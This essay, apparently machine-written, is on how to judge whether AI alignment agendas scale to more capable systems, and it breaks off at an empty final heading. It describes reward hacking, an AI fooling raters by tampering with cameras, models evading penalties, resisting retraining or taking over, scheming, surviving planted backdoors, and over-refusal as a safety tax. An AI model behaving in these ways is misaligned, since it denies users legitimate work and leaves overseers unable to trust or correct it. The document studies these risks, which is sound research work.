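# Scalable by design or scalable by hope: how to judge whether an AI alignment agenda could work for far more capable systems

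## What it means for an alignment method to scale

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend. A system can be excellent at planning or programming and still work towards something its users never wanted, and this mismatch matters more as the system becomes more capable. An alignment agenda is a research programme with a stated or implied account of how it would prevent the mismatch. Researchers can test their methods only on current systems, but much of the worry is about later ones, up to broadly superhuman AI, which would outperform people at nearly all cognitive work. Every agenda therefore needs a reason to think its method would also work on those later systems, and the reasons researchers give vary greatly in strength.

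### How developers train present models

A developer first pre-trains a model by passing billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through a neural network and adjusting the strengths of its internal connections whenever it makes mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science of general-purpose AI, reports that this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which contains a wide range of information but has not yet been trained to be useful.

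In post-training, which comes next, developers may give the model examples to copy. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an output, receives a score and shifts towards outputs that score well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, and developers use the comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, to estimate what people would prefer. Good human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so developers increasingly let another AI model compare the answers. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) describes this practice, usually called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. In mathematics and coding, a program can often check the answer directly. Anthropic's July 2026 description of its model Claude Opus 5 follows the same order, with pre-training first and then post-training towards the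 values in a document the company calls Claude's constitution. Crowd workers help with post-training by choosing the answers they prefer.

Each of these scores is a proxy for something that developers cannot measure. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines the "proxy gap" for a given prompt and output as the output's true value, which nobody observes, minus the reward used in training. The gap causes problems when the true value and the reward rank two outputs differently. Early in training the rankings mostly agree, since an answer that earns a high score is usually decent. Further optimisation can push the model towards outputs unlike any that people rated, where superficial marks of quality may dominate the score. The reward then rises while the true value falls, which researchers call reward hacking.

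### Why supervision gets harder

Human judgement is the main check on this process, and it weakens once a model knows more than the people who score it. Paul Christiano, who now directs the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, gave an example about a decade ago in *Scalable AI control*. A user presses a button to reward a learning system for doing a task well, and the system becomes a world-class party planner. The user can no longer tell an excellent plan from one that only looks excellent, so training selects for plans that look excellent. Holding the party would show whether the plan was good, but few tasks are so cheap to test. Christiano points out in *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment* that a real test of a plan for a city could cost billions of dollars.

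When a person can read the record of what a model did and see the fault, developers can change the training and check again. They can't do this if the model's actions are too complex to follow or its faults are too subtle to notice. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, describes this as a loss of ground truth. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), he judged that this had not really happened yet. Transcripts were sometimes long enough for AI help to be useful, but people could still understand what the models were doing.

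More recent evidence is less encouraging. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks such as spotting deception or an unsafe plan by an AI agent. Unaided committees of three people were right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right 65.3% of the time. When raters were given three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale, overall accuracy barely changed (61.7%), but accuracy on the questions Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. A second form of help, in which Google's Gemini model split each task into parts, raised overall accuracy to 64.5% but cut accuracy on Gemini's own errors from 36.2% to 21.8%. In both cases, people with AI help were worse at catching the AI's mistakes, which is what a supervisor is for.

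These figures compare conditions and don't establish that the help caused the drop. The raters were also crowd workers, and the researchers chose tasks because models do poorly on them. Hubinger could be right that a specialist with time to read would catch most faults. But much training feedback comes from crowd workers, who already have trouble catching them.

### Christiano's definition, and two other uses of the word

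In *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment*, Christiano calls a technique scalable if it works "just as well" after the underlying learning system becomes much more powerful, whether through more data, faster computers, richer kinds of model or better optimisation algorithms. He also wants alignment methods to be secure against adversaries and to add little overhead compared with unaligned AI.

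Capability is not a single quantity that rises steadily, so anyone who claims that a method scales has to say what kind of progress it would survive. For systems that learn from a score, *Scalable AI control* suggests imagining a system that always finds the output with the highest possible reward, then asking whether the method depends on the system falling short of that limit. The reward button fails this test because a strong enough learner might manipulate, deceive or threaten the user to get the button pressed.

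A method can also stay safe and still not scale. Christiano's example is a car that learns to drive by copying a human driver. However good the learning system becomes, the car will never drive much better than a person, and it will even copy the human delay before braking. Copying limits the car's behaviour at any level of capability, but as learning systems improve, the car falls further behind one that works out its own way of driving.

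A method can scale even if it requires some extra effort. Christiano would accept a method that makes each new system one per cent harder to deploy, or one that takes a fixed amount of work to adapt to each new problem. He rules out a method that keeps working as systems become more capable only if someone later has a new insight or does an amount of work that is large compared with the rest of AI research.

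Many machine-learning papers use "scale" in a different sense, to mean running cheaply on more data. In *ABC-Align*, Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call human preference data "expensive and difficult to scale" and propose using plentiful AI labels, with a small set of human labels to correct their bias. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026), a paper on image generators, presents a similar correction as a step towards "scalable human–AI alignment". These savings are useful, but they do not solve Christiano's problem, because the correction is only as good as the human labels it uses. When people cannot tell a good output from a bad one, a small set of their labels contains the same mistakes as a large one.

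"Scalable oversight" refers to a problem and, by extension, to the methods people propose for solving it. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem as supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites both this definition and an older one from Dario Amodei and colleagues (2016), who defined it as making effective use of limited human oversight during training. The methods include debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge, and amplification, in which a person breaks a hard question into parts and hands them to AI assistants.

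A method for scalable oversight may not itself scale. Bowman and colleagues tried about the simplest such method, letting people chat with an unreliable AI assistant, and those people scored higher than either the assistant alone or they themselves did without help. The 2022 result was encouraging, but it was not an argument that the same would hold with a much stronger assistant. Raters in the 2026 experiment, who had different tasks and other forms of help, did not reliably benefit. According to *Comprehension Audits*, there is no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production, so experience offers little guidance either way.

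### Scalable by hope and scalable by design

An agenda is scalable by hope if its only argument for working on more capable systems is that it works on present ones. Hand-written reward functions are the standard example, and *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes one that failed with larger networks. The researchers wanted to shorten the average journey in a traffic simulation, but they rewarded the AI for high average speed, which seems nearly equivalent. Small networks learned to merge their car onto the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp and left it there. The many cars already on the highway then kept up their speed, so the average rose even though the stopped car made no progress.

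Anyone who had tested only the small networks would have called that reward function a success. The researchers tested nine flawed rewards across simulations of traffic, an epidemic, blood-sugar control and an Atari game. In five of them, more capable agents did worse by the true measure, and in four of those five the drop came suddenly at some threshold of size, so the earlier trend gave little warning. The other four rewards held up over the whole range tested, but nothing in the small networks' results showed which rewards would do so.

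An agenda is scalable by design if it gives an argument, with its assumptions stated, that its method would keep working at any capability in its range. Some mathematical work on oversight has this form. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises proofs about debate and about protocols with a single AI "prover", the system that makes a claim. The proofs treat a task as a computation that occasionally needs a human judgement. A simple checking algorithm runs the protocol and needs only a few of those judgements to catch a wrong claim. The guarantee covers dishonest provers, and the argument as outlined does not require the prover to be weak or clumsy.

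Such an argument still assumes that the task fits the required form, and it treats human judgements as correct by definition. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* drops the second assumption and allows for human error. Its guarantee then depends on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. If a more persuasive AI made people err more often, the guarantee would again depend on the AI's capability. "By design" therefore describes the kind of argument offered for an agenda, which may still be a bad argument.

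"Scalable by design" and "scalable by hope" are plain descriptions, not terms researchers use, and real agendas may not divide so cleanly. ARC uses the term "scalable alignment". In 2024 it contrasted its work with the iterative approach of many practitioners, who improve their methods as problems show up, and argued that today's leading methods could fail on more intelligent systems in ways that are already foreseeable. ARC looks for algorithms that are more likely to last. When an algorithm's success depends on an unknown fact, such as how advanced AI generalises from its training, ARC tries to assume the worst instead of extrapolating from present systems. It alternates between proposing algorithms and looking for ways to break them.

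### Why the judgement has to come early

Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (August 2026) explains why AI developers may not be able to wait for failures and then repair them, as would be reasonable in most engineering. Penalising bad behaviour in training could produce a model that still seeks reward but is better at avoiding the penalty. If developers would retrain such a model after discovering a failure, it has an incentive to prevent both the discovery and the retraining. Christiano thinks present systems are not yet able to take over, but that very powerful and widely deployed ones probably could stop people from ever regaining control. The decisive evidence against a method would then arrive too late for anyone to act on it. Hubinger describes a similar problem as "one-shotting alignment", in which developers may need confidence in a training process whose results they cannot reliably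 check.

Christiano puts the chance that existing methods break down before broadly superhuman AI at 20–30%, meaning that developers could no longer get competitive work out of an AI system without it taking over. He makes clear that the number is a guess. It implies a 70–80% chance that existing methods are good enough in principle, though developers might still apply them badly. A decade earlier he was more relaxed, and guessed that doing nothing special about control would probably turn out fine. Even then he asked for scalable methods, just as a car designer works on safety features without expecting next year's model to be deadly. People can ask whether a method scales without being pessimistic, and asking spares them from having to predict the exact point at which an unscalable method will fail, which Christiano thinks people are easily too optimistic about.

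To judge an agenda, an evaluator first writes down what it is meant to achieve and up to what level of capability, then asks what trade-offs the method requires and whether it would keep working without new ideas. The evaluator next looks for concrete scenarios in which the method fails, and considers what would happen if the AI were more capable, less capable, or much better at some skills than others. These tests reveal the agenda's empirical assumptions, and the verdict depends on how plausible those assumptions are.

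## Writing down what an agenda promises and up to what level of capability

A claim such as "human feedback makes AI safer" is too vague to test, because almost any result is compatible with it. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that researchers should treat a safety claim as a conjecture that has to survive severe tests, and that a list of past successes is not such a test. If a model behaves well in 99.9% of cases, the other 0.1% are the informative ones, because the claim was that they would not happen. An evaluator can apply this standard to an agenda only after someone has written down what would count as failure. A usable record lists the algorithm or intervention, the safety property it promises, the range of capability it covers, the overhead its supporters expect, and the assumptions they acknowledge.

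### Filling in the entries

The description of the algorithm should let another researcher work out what happens at each stage of training and use. Many proposals are less precise. Christiano's 2021 post *My research methodology* discusses imitative generalisation, which would replace an AI's unreadable model of the world with one that a person can understand. He calls the algorithm "quite vague" and treats it as a family of algorithms that differ in what counts as understandable and in how they search for such a model. For a family, the record has to specify whether the promise is that every version works or only that some version does, which nobody has yet found. A critic can refute the first promise with one bad case, but can hardly refute the second.

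The safety property needs the same care, because researchers promise different things when they promise alignment. Christiano aims to avoid "egregious misalignment", in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists correction. This excludes an AI that honestly misunderstands a request. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) discusses research programmes that instead aim to estimate the probability that the next generation of AI agent is not scheming (secretly working towards goals of its own). The estimate should show low risk and be calibrated, so that if researchers gave many such risks a 1% chance, about 1% of them would come true.

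Nobody can directly measure whether an advanced AI is scheming, so researchers use proxies, such as honesty tests, probes of a network's internal activity, and experiments on models deliberately trained to misbehave. They then judge how much they can infer from the results about the AI they care about. The record should therefore list the proxy alongside the property the agenda promises. Otherwise, readers could easily mistake a good score on an honesty test for the promised result.

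A rough estimate of overhead is much better than none. Christiano imagines researchers who have shown that the aligned version of a training problem is harder by only a bounded amount. They would still need to find out whether it is 1.01 times as hard as the unaligned version or 101 times as hard. The overhead of building a safe system can also differ from the overhead of running it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, gives the example of a safety method that makes an AI run a thousand times slower, which would destroy much of the benefit of having the AI.

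*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) has a good format for recording assumptions, a table that gives each one a verdict. Some are "felicitous falsehoods", simplifications that are true enough to rely on, and some of these have a possible "defeater", a reason they might stop being true enough. For example, one assumption is that capability grows with computing power and data. The verdict is that this has held so far but may not continue all the way to superintelligence. An alignment agenda could list its own assumptions in this way, with the evidence for each and the level of capability at which it might fail.

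Machine-learning researchers already do some of this. The author checklist in *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment* (2025) covers a paper's main claims, its strong assumptions, how far the results should generalise and how efficient the algorithms are. But the efficiency item concerns how algorithms scale with dataset size, so a researcher could answer it fully without considering a more capable AI.

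### How the range changes the verdict

Whether a method passes can depend on the highest level of capability it is meant to cover. The traffic reward that Pan and colleagues tested worked for small networks but failed for larger ones, so a record that covered only small networks would have been correct but of little use to anyone planning to build larger ones.

Carlsmith chooses a range explicitly. By superintelligent AI he means AI that is far better than any human expert at basically every cognitive task where that is possible. It need not be the most powerful AI that anyone could ever build, and he calls a system that only just qualifies a "minimal superintelligence". He counts the alignment problem as solved if people meet four conditions:

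- **Safety:** they avoid a loss of control, in which AI systems that seek power against the intentions of their users and designers end up as the dominant actors on the planet.
- **Benefits:** they gain access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI.
- **Creation:** they build superintelligent AI agents.
- **Elicitation:** they become able to draw out those agents' main useful abilities safely, getting roughly the performance of an agent that is trying its best.

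Some agendas promise less than this, so it would be unfair to judge them against all of it. Carlsmith calls the problem "avoided" if people never build superintelligent agents, and "handled" if they build them but can use them safely only in very restricted conditions or for a few tasks, such as mathematical research. Either outcome might still bring most of the benefits, with help from other kinds of AI or enhanced human thinking.

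Others set a more demanding standard, "safety at all scales", which would put people in a position to proceed safely to the most powerful AI agents that are physically possible. Carlsmith thinks people sometimes mean this by a "scalable" solution. Sometimes they mean something stricter, that the same techniques must work at every scale, and sometimes only that an approach keeps working from roughly human-level AI to minimal superintelligence. Two researchers can therefore agree that a method is scalable while one has a far wider range of capability in mind.

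Carlsmith does not require safety at all scales because he doubts that people today should try to foresee every problem with the most extreme systems. They could hand most of that work to a safe minimal superintelligence. If it tried its hardest and reported that it could find no safe way to go further, people would have been unlikely to find one without it. The record should include the assumption, which Carlsmith acknowledges, that the AI would choose to help make its successors safe.

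"Fully competitive safety" adds that developers must be able to scale up safely while keeping pace with even extremely incautious rivals, so the overhead of safety has to be tiny. Carlsmith asks only that the overhead be low enough to prevent a loss of control, given the rivals who actually exist. He notes that nearly every developer has reason to fear losing control of its own AI, so better information about the risks might make a reckless developer more careful, and safety techniques shared by others would reduce the overhead of being careful. An overhead that is acceptable among cautious developers could be too high in a race, so the record should state what competition the agenda's supporters expect.

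"Permanent safety" would protect people from loss of control forever. Carlsmith thinks aiming for this means trying to "grip too hard" on the future. He would rather put future people in a position to get safe, superintelligent help with their own problems.

Carlsmith's definition is modest enough that someone could solve alignment and still face disaster soon afterwards, if a rogue AI were already loose or the developer with the solution had too little power compared with its rivals. A method that works on a minimal superintelligence but fails on anything much stronger could satisfy his definition, provided nobody relied on it for the stronger systems, but it would not be scalable in Christiano's sense. An evaluator should first judge an agenda over the range of capability its supporters claim, and then ask separately whether that range is enough.

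### How strong the case has to be

Two agendas can promise the same thing over the same range and differ in how hard anyone has tried to prove them wrong. A commenter on Christiano's post set out five standards, from the least demanding to the most:

1. **Naive:** researchers are satisfied when they can tell a story about how the method works.
2. **Typical-case:** they have tried hard to think of ways it could fail, and failure still does not seem the most likely outcome.
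3. **Worst-case:** they have tried hard and cannot think of any plausible way it could fail.
4. **Ordinary paranoia:** they cannot think of any logically and physically possible way it could fail.
5. **Security mindset:** they can also write out an argument that it will not fail, from fairly concrete premises that avoid value-laden terms and are each very likely to be true.

The commenter expected many AI companies to settle for the naive standard, and the better ones, with large and respected safety teams, to reach the typical-case standard. The commenter took the worst-case standard to be Christiano's own method.

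Christiano accepted most of this but saw little difference between the worst-case standard and ordinary paranoia. Both depend on how far-fetched a failure has to be before researchers may ignore it, and he saw no need to draw a firm line. As researchers work on a method, the most plausible remaining failure should become less plausible, until it is obviously not a concern. He described the security mindset as a later stopping point for the same kind of work, and expected experiments to replace much of the theory before anyone got that far.

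If the middle of the ladder is a spectrum, the label "worst-case" is not very informative by itself. As the commenter also noticed, a researcher who quickly dismisses strange scenarios is working to the typical-case standard, and one who dismisses almost nothing is close to ordinary paranoia. A record is more informative if it describes the strangest failure the agenda's supporters took seriously, the mildest one they dismissed, and why they dismissed it.

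Even the top of the ladder falls short of certainty. In the same discussion, Christiano guessed that for almost any working computer system with "provable security", a layperson with a theoretical background could quickly describe attacks that the proof does not rule out. He did not expect a proof of safety for AI. At best, he hoped for convincing arguments and some years in which people tried to find a plausible failure and could not.

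### A worked record: training on human ratings of outcomes

Christiano's post describes a simple algorithm that makes a good test case. He offers it as a starting point to improve on, but it closely resembles the reinforcement learning from human feedback that developers use today. An AI observes the world through cameras and acts through motors. Developers train one network to predict what the cameras will show after a given series of actions. People watch the predicted videos and rate them, and the developers train a second network to predict those ratings. When the AI is in use, it searches for plans that lead to futures people would rate highly.

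A careful supporter might fill in the record like this:

| Entry | Training on human ratings of outcomes |
|---|---|
| Algorithm | Predict the video that would follow from each plan, learn how people rate such videos, and choose plans with high predicted ratings |
| Safety property | The AI does not strategically deceive people or resist correction |
| Range of capability | AI whose plans the raters understand well enough to notice the harmful ones |
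| Overhead | The cost of collecting ratings, as a share of the training budget, and any slowdown when the AI is in use |
| Assumptions | A future that looks good on camera is good; raters notice when a plan gains influence by hidden means; the network that predicts ratings stays accurate on unfamiliar videos |

Supporters could make the safety property much easier to satisfy by writing that the AI "chooses plans people rate highly". But that is little more than a description of the algorithm, and it would still be true of an AI that had learned to fool its raters.

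The range in this record depends on how the AI compares with its raters, so network size and test scores would not be enough to tell whether a system falls inside it. Beyond that range, the AI might find a plan that tampers with the cameras and shows people a false but pleasant picture. In 2021 Christiano thought something like this was pretty likely eventually, though far from certain, and that it might take a long time. The method could therefore work as promised over the range in the table. If a supporter extended the range to broadly superhuman AI, the assumption that raters notice hidden influence would become very hard to defend, and the method would fail the worst-case standard.

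Christiano sketches the algorithm in some detail but does not state the range of capability over which it should work or measure its overhead. He imagines spending 10% of the budget on human evaluations only as an example of how to make the description more concrete. These gaps do no harm here because he expects the method to fail, but they matter more when supporters leave them in a serious proposal.

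There is little systematic evidence about how often that happens. In a pilot study, Navaie checked ten alignment papers for five features. Nine had a substantive discussion of limitations or remaining risk, and four reported worst-case or adversarial results. None cited an independent replication, audit or outside attempt to break its central claim. Only one person coded the papers, and with a sample of ten, the true share with an independent check could be as high as about 28%. A separate audit of eight papers found almost no structured lists of uncertainties or numerical estimates of remaining risk. Researchers evidently acknowledge their assumptions, but usually in a few paragraphs of prose, which makes the assumptions hard to test one by one.

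Navaie's pilot did not count how many papers state a range of capability or an overhead. These are probably the most common omissions, since a researcher can report a good result on today's models without mentioning either. When the range is missing, an evaluator can record both the narrow range over which someone has tested the method and the wide range that supporters imply when they present it as a way to align advanced AI. For human ratings, the narrow range covers models whose work raters can check, and the wide one may extend to broadly superhuman AI. An agenda is scalable by hope if its supporters' only argument for extending the method from the narrow range to the wide one is that results have been good so far.

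## Requiring that a method be both competitive and scalable

An agenda's overhead and the range of capability over which it works are recorded separately, and a method can do very well on one while failing on the other. In *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment*, Christiano asks for both, along with security against adversaries, and expects most research programmes to fall short.

### The three requirements and the reasons for them

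A secure method works acceptably even when an adversary controls the AI's surroundings. No system can perform well on every possible input, so Christiano asks only that the AI never respond to a bad input by actively trying to hurt people, at least while people keep physical control of the hardware and the training process. Much software works well enough until somebody attacks it, so ordinary use doesn't reveal the weakness. Christiano worries less about human attackers than about a future in which anyone or anything with money can launch an attack and profit from it.

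A competitive method needs little extra engineering, data or computation, and leaves developers free to use whatever AI techniques work best. If no such method exists, developers have to give up some efficiency to keep reliable control. The developers who accept the greatest risk of catastrophe will then tend to build the most efficient systems.

Scalability matters most if AI progress is fast. Once AI systems do much of the research, capabilities could change too quickly for people to fix their alignment methods.

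Christiano worries that people will be too optimistic about when an unscalable method fails, and he makes all three requirements strict for the same reason. Someone who accepts a less competitive method has to guess how far it will fall behind. If a method forbids a certain training technique, for example, it is clearly not competitive in general, but it is very hard to know how much its users would lose. That uncertainty makes it tempting to conclude that things will probably be fine. A strict requirement calls for an argument that other people can check, for instance by searching for counterexamples.

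Christiano applies the same reasoning to the hope that alignment will get easier once researchers have more computing power. Anyone who believes this should be able to explain how the extra computing power would help, and a precise enough explanation would itself be a scalable proposal.

This is a good reason to distrust optimistic forecasts, but a method that misses the standard may still work in practice, even if nobody can defend it in advance.

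### Why the two tests belong together

Christiano points out that it is easy to avoid building unsafe AI, since one can build a spreadsheet instead. A spreadsheet stays safe however much machine learning improves, but it can't do the work people want from AI. An unaligned model is fully competitive because it has no alignment overhead, but it may be dangerous. Building either one requires no progress on alignment, so an agenda that is only scalable or only competitive may not have made any.

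*Scalable AI control* combines both tests in the single goal of minimising the gap between how well AI can serve human values and how well it can pursue other values. By that measure, the spreadsheet fails immediately, while the car that copies a human driver fails gradually as other cars improve.

A method that fails to scale also delays the developer who uses it. Suppose the method needs six months of new research before it works on each new generation of AI. If a generation lasts two years, the developer is late by a quarter of a generation, which might be tolerable. If generations start arriving every six months, the developer is a whole generation behind, even though the method needs no more work per generation than before.

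Conversely, if a method's overhead keeps rising with capability, developers will eventually stop using it, and it will then protect nobody even if it would still have worked.

### What counts as a cost

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) divides competitiveness into two parts. Training competitiveness is whether a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use the method to build an AI without losing that lead. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system can do the jobs for which people want advanced AI.

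A proposal can be competitive on training cost but not on performance, or the reverse. Hubinger considers a version of amplification in which a model learns to imitate a person who answers questions with the model's help. A human overseer, aided by an earlier version of the model, regularly inspects the new one for deception. Training might be too expensive if the models are so opaque that they rarely pass inspection. Performance depends instead on whether people can break every hard problem into easier parts. If some problems need a flash of insight that no group of people passing questions to one another can reproduce, the finished system won't be able to solve them, even if it was cheap to train.

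The blog post *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* divides the costs differently. A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned system. A development tax is the money, computing power and researchers' time that alignment takes, and a time-to-deployment tax is the delay before release. The delay should be counted separately because a rich developer can pay for more computing power but often cannot make up lost months by spending more.

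### Overhead as systems grow

*Directions and desiderata* also gives a more exact criterion for success. As AI systems become more powerful, the share of resources used for alignment should fall towards zero, counting both research and the extra resources needed to run the system. Resource use of this kind is called sublinear because it grows more slowly than the total.

Suppose that alignment initially adds 20% to the compute a system needs, and that this extra compute grows as the system's base compute raised to some power α. When the base compute grows by a factor of k, the overhead becomes 20% × k^(α − 1).

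| Exponent α | Overhead at the start | With 1,000 times the compute | With 1,000,000 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20% | about 5% | about 1.3% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1.1 | 20% | about 40% | about 80% |

At an exponent of 0.8, the compute needed for alignment still grows about 250-fold when total compute grows 1,000-fold, but it becomes a much smaller share of the total. At an exponent of 1.1, its share doubles. A short experiment could easily miss the difference between exponents of 1 and 1.1, because after a tenfold increase in compute the overhead would be only 25% instead of 20%.

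To judge whether a method is affordable, an evaluator needs to know the starting level of its overhead as well as the exponent. The constant 1% overhead that Christiano would accept fails the sublinear criterion. A method whose overhead starts at 100 times the cost of the unaligned system and grows with an exponent of 0.8 would meet the criterion, but after a thousandfold increase in compute, the overhead would still be 25 times the unaligned system's cost.

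How the safety overhead changes during development also matters. *safety tax functions* treats the required spending on safety, as a share of spending on capabilities, as a curve that can rise and fall as a technology develops. It suggests that the difficulty of getting everyone to spend enough depends mostly on how high the curve peaks, then on how suddenly the peak arrives and how long it lasts, and least on the level where the curve finally settles. The ranking is a plausible guess, and it exposes a weakness in the sublinear criterion, which concerns only the long run. If the overhead reached 1,000% just as AI became dangerous, a later fall towards zero would be little help.

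### Attempts to measure the trend

In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) tries to measure such exponents separately for each kind of misbehaviour. One analysis uses public data on adversarial training, in which researchers search for inputs that fool a model and then train the model on them. The models were small text classifiers of eight sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). The compute needed to reduce the attacks' success rate to 10% grew as model size to the power 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78). Pretraining compute grew in proportion to model size, so the share of compute used for defence fell from about 0.3% to 0.03% as models got larger.

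Christiano hopes for this pattern, but the tests used an equally strong attack at every model size. A stronger model may face stronger attackers, which the security requirement also covers.

Canale also ran a pilot on language models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The compute needed to correct false answers hardly changed with size (an exponent of −0.05). For sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, the estimated exponent was 0.89, but this was too uncertain to show whether the share would fall. A third test used a planted backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. When the researcher knew the trigger, training removed the backdoor within 128 to 256 examples, but training without the trigger left it in place at four of the five model sizes. Canale makes no claim about how today's leading models would behave.

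The backdoor result is the most worrying for an evaluator, because it suggests that low overhead can mean nobody has found the failures that need correcting. An overhead estimate is useful only if the researchers can tell when they have reached the safety target.

Canale also proves that small models can make a method's overhead at larger scales look too low when the total is a sum of parts that grow at different rates. Suppose the 20% overhead consists of 19 points with an exponent of 0.8 and a single point with an exponent of 1.2. After a thousandfold increase in compute, the total falls to about 9%. After a millionfold increase it rises to 17%, and after a billionfold increase it is 63%. A researcher who stopped measuring after the thousandfold increase would see the overhead falling and might reasonably, but wrongly, expect it to keep falling.

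Some losses of capability from alignment may never fall to zero. *What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) models these losses by assuming that a network represents safety and each of its abilities as directions in a space. If the safety direction overlaps with an ability's direction, changing one affects the other. Part of the overlap comes from the nature of the tasks and does not shrink as the network grows. The rest comes from crowding, and in the simplest case equals the number of unrelated abilities divided by the number of dimensions. With 100 such abilities, it falls from 10% to 1% as the dimensions grow from 1,000 to 10,000. If the number of abilities also grows tenfold, it stays at 10%. A larger network therefore reduces this part of the loss only if the number of abilities grows more slowly than the number of dimensions.

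Evidence from finished models is mixed. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) measured a narrow kind of safety tax, which is how much more often models refuse sensitive questions than harmless ones. Across 17 models, it found no clear relationship between this tax and model size (the correlation was 0.17, which could easily be due to chance), but the training recipe made a large difference. Seventeen models are too few to rule out a modest trend, but the result does not support the idea that increasing model size alone will eliminate the tax.

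### What developers pay now

Anthropic's safeguards against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, now need much less compute. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) used separate models to screen Claude's inputs and outputs. This added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model and raised refusals of users' requests by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a replacement that runs a lightweight first check and sends only about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier that uses more compute. The new system needs 3.5% of the compute of its predecessor and refused 0.05% of real queries. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design that reviews such safeguards, cites Anthropic's own estimate that the overhead is roughly 1% of compute.

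That is a large saving in about a year, and it makes a starting overhead of 20% look less alarming. But the saving came from a better design, not from running the old design on a bigger model, so it is weak evidence about the exponent. The classifiers also address misuse by people, a much narrower problem than keeping an AI from deceiving its developers.

OpenAI's recent monitoring is closer to that second problem, and it adds more overhead. Constantin reported in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (2026) that the system watches the company's riskiest internal work and adds about 20% to the compute that work uses. OpenAI said it would not bill customers for the monitoring. No series of such figures across several generations of models is public, so nobody outside the company can tell which row of the table the monitoring belongs in.

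Developers are more likely to use a method that is easy to adopt and has little effect on a model's capabilities. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) makes this argument for adding synthetic text about AI behaviour to a model's training data. The technique needs no new algorithm or type of network, and it appears to have only a marginal effect on general capabilities. Developers could adopt it without much persuasion, but that doesn't show whether it would still work on a far more capable model.

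### Whether competitiveness belongs to the method or the race

Hubinger's definition of training competitiveness refers to a team with a reasonable lead, so the same procedure could pass for a developer two years ahead of its rivals and fail for one that is a month ahead. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* argues that the kind of competitiveness that matters depends on how events unfold. It rates value learning, which trains advanced AI to have human values, as strong on performance and fairly strong on cost, but likely to be ready late. The delay would matter less if AI gradually took over the economy, because people would have time to get the method right.

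How much a method adds to the cost of a given system depends mostly on the method, but developers' ability to bear that cost depends on their rivals, their customers and the law. The two aren't entirely separate, because overhead is relative to the best unaligned system. If a rival invents a training technique that the method can't accommodate, the method becomes less competitive even though it hasn't changed. This is one reason Christiano wants alignment methods to work with a very wide range of AI techniques.

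In August 2026, OpenAI gave an example of how much delay and overhead a developer will accept. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited a security incident involving the code-hosting firm Hugging Face and early evidence that the company's Astra model might have dangerous hacking abilities. According to Constantin, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release and put its largest planned run on hold, while Anthropic said it did not need to slow down. A leading developer was willing to accept a delay and a 20% overhead even though its rival was not pausing. This does not show that it would accept a 100% overhead or a two-year delay.

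### Accepting costly methods

Christiano distinguishes between reducing the alignment tax and finding ways to get it paid, such as coordinating so that everyone pays (summarised on the EA Forum's *alignment tax* page). If a law made every developer use the same expensive safeguard, none would lose ground to a domestic rival by using it. A method with a 50% overhead could then be usable, and researchers would have been wrong to abandon it years earlier for being uncompetitive.

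Developers might also avoid paying for the highest level of safety on every task. The forum post *can the safety tax be highly concentrated* proposes using expensive, very safe AI agents only for tasks that carry catastrophic risk, which are less than 1% of the total. If those agents cost ten times as much as ordinary ones and handled 1% of otherwise similar tasks, the total cost would rise by only 9%. Anthropic's newer classifiers save compute in a similar way. But the saving depends on recognising dangerous tasks beforehand, and an AI trying to deceive its developers could make a dangerous task look routine.

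Christiano accepts that society will be able and willing to sacrifice something for reliable alignment, but he argues that coordination gets harder as the sacrifice grows. Enforcing rules is already difficult within one country and harder between countries, because a country that holds back its own AI industry risks falling behind a less careful one. He has a similar objection to keeping AI at or below human level for safety, because people would give up most of the benefits, and the limit would last only while everyone with access to AI kept to it.

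His more recent view is not much more hopeful. In *Returning to ARC*, he thinks a four-year delay of uncontrollable AI is less likely than not, even after dramatic evidence of severe risk. This is one person's forecast, and a safeguard that costs 30% more may be far easier to agree on than a four-year halt. Still, the forecast gives even those who favour regulation a reason to keep working on cheaper methods, since a cheap safeguard is easier to make compulsory.

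An agenda that relies on coordination can still be serious if its record includes that condition. People can assess the claim that a method "works at 50% overhead if the leading AI countries enforce it for ten years", but omitting the enforcement condition would make the claim look much stronger than it is.

### If the requirements are impossible to meet

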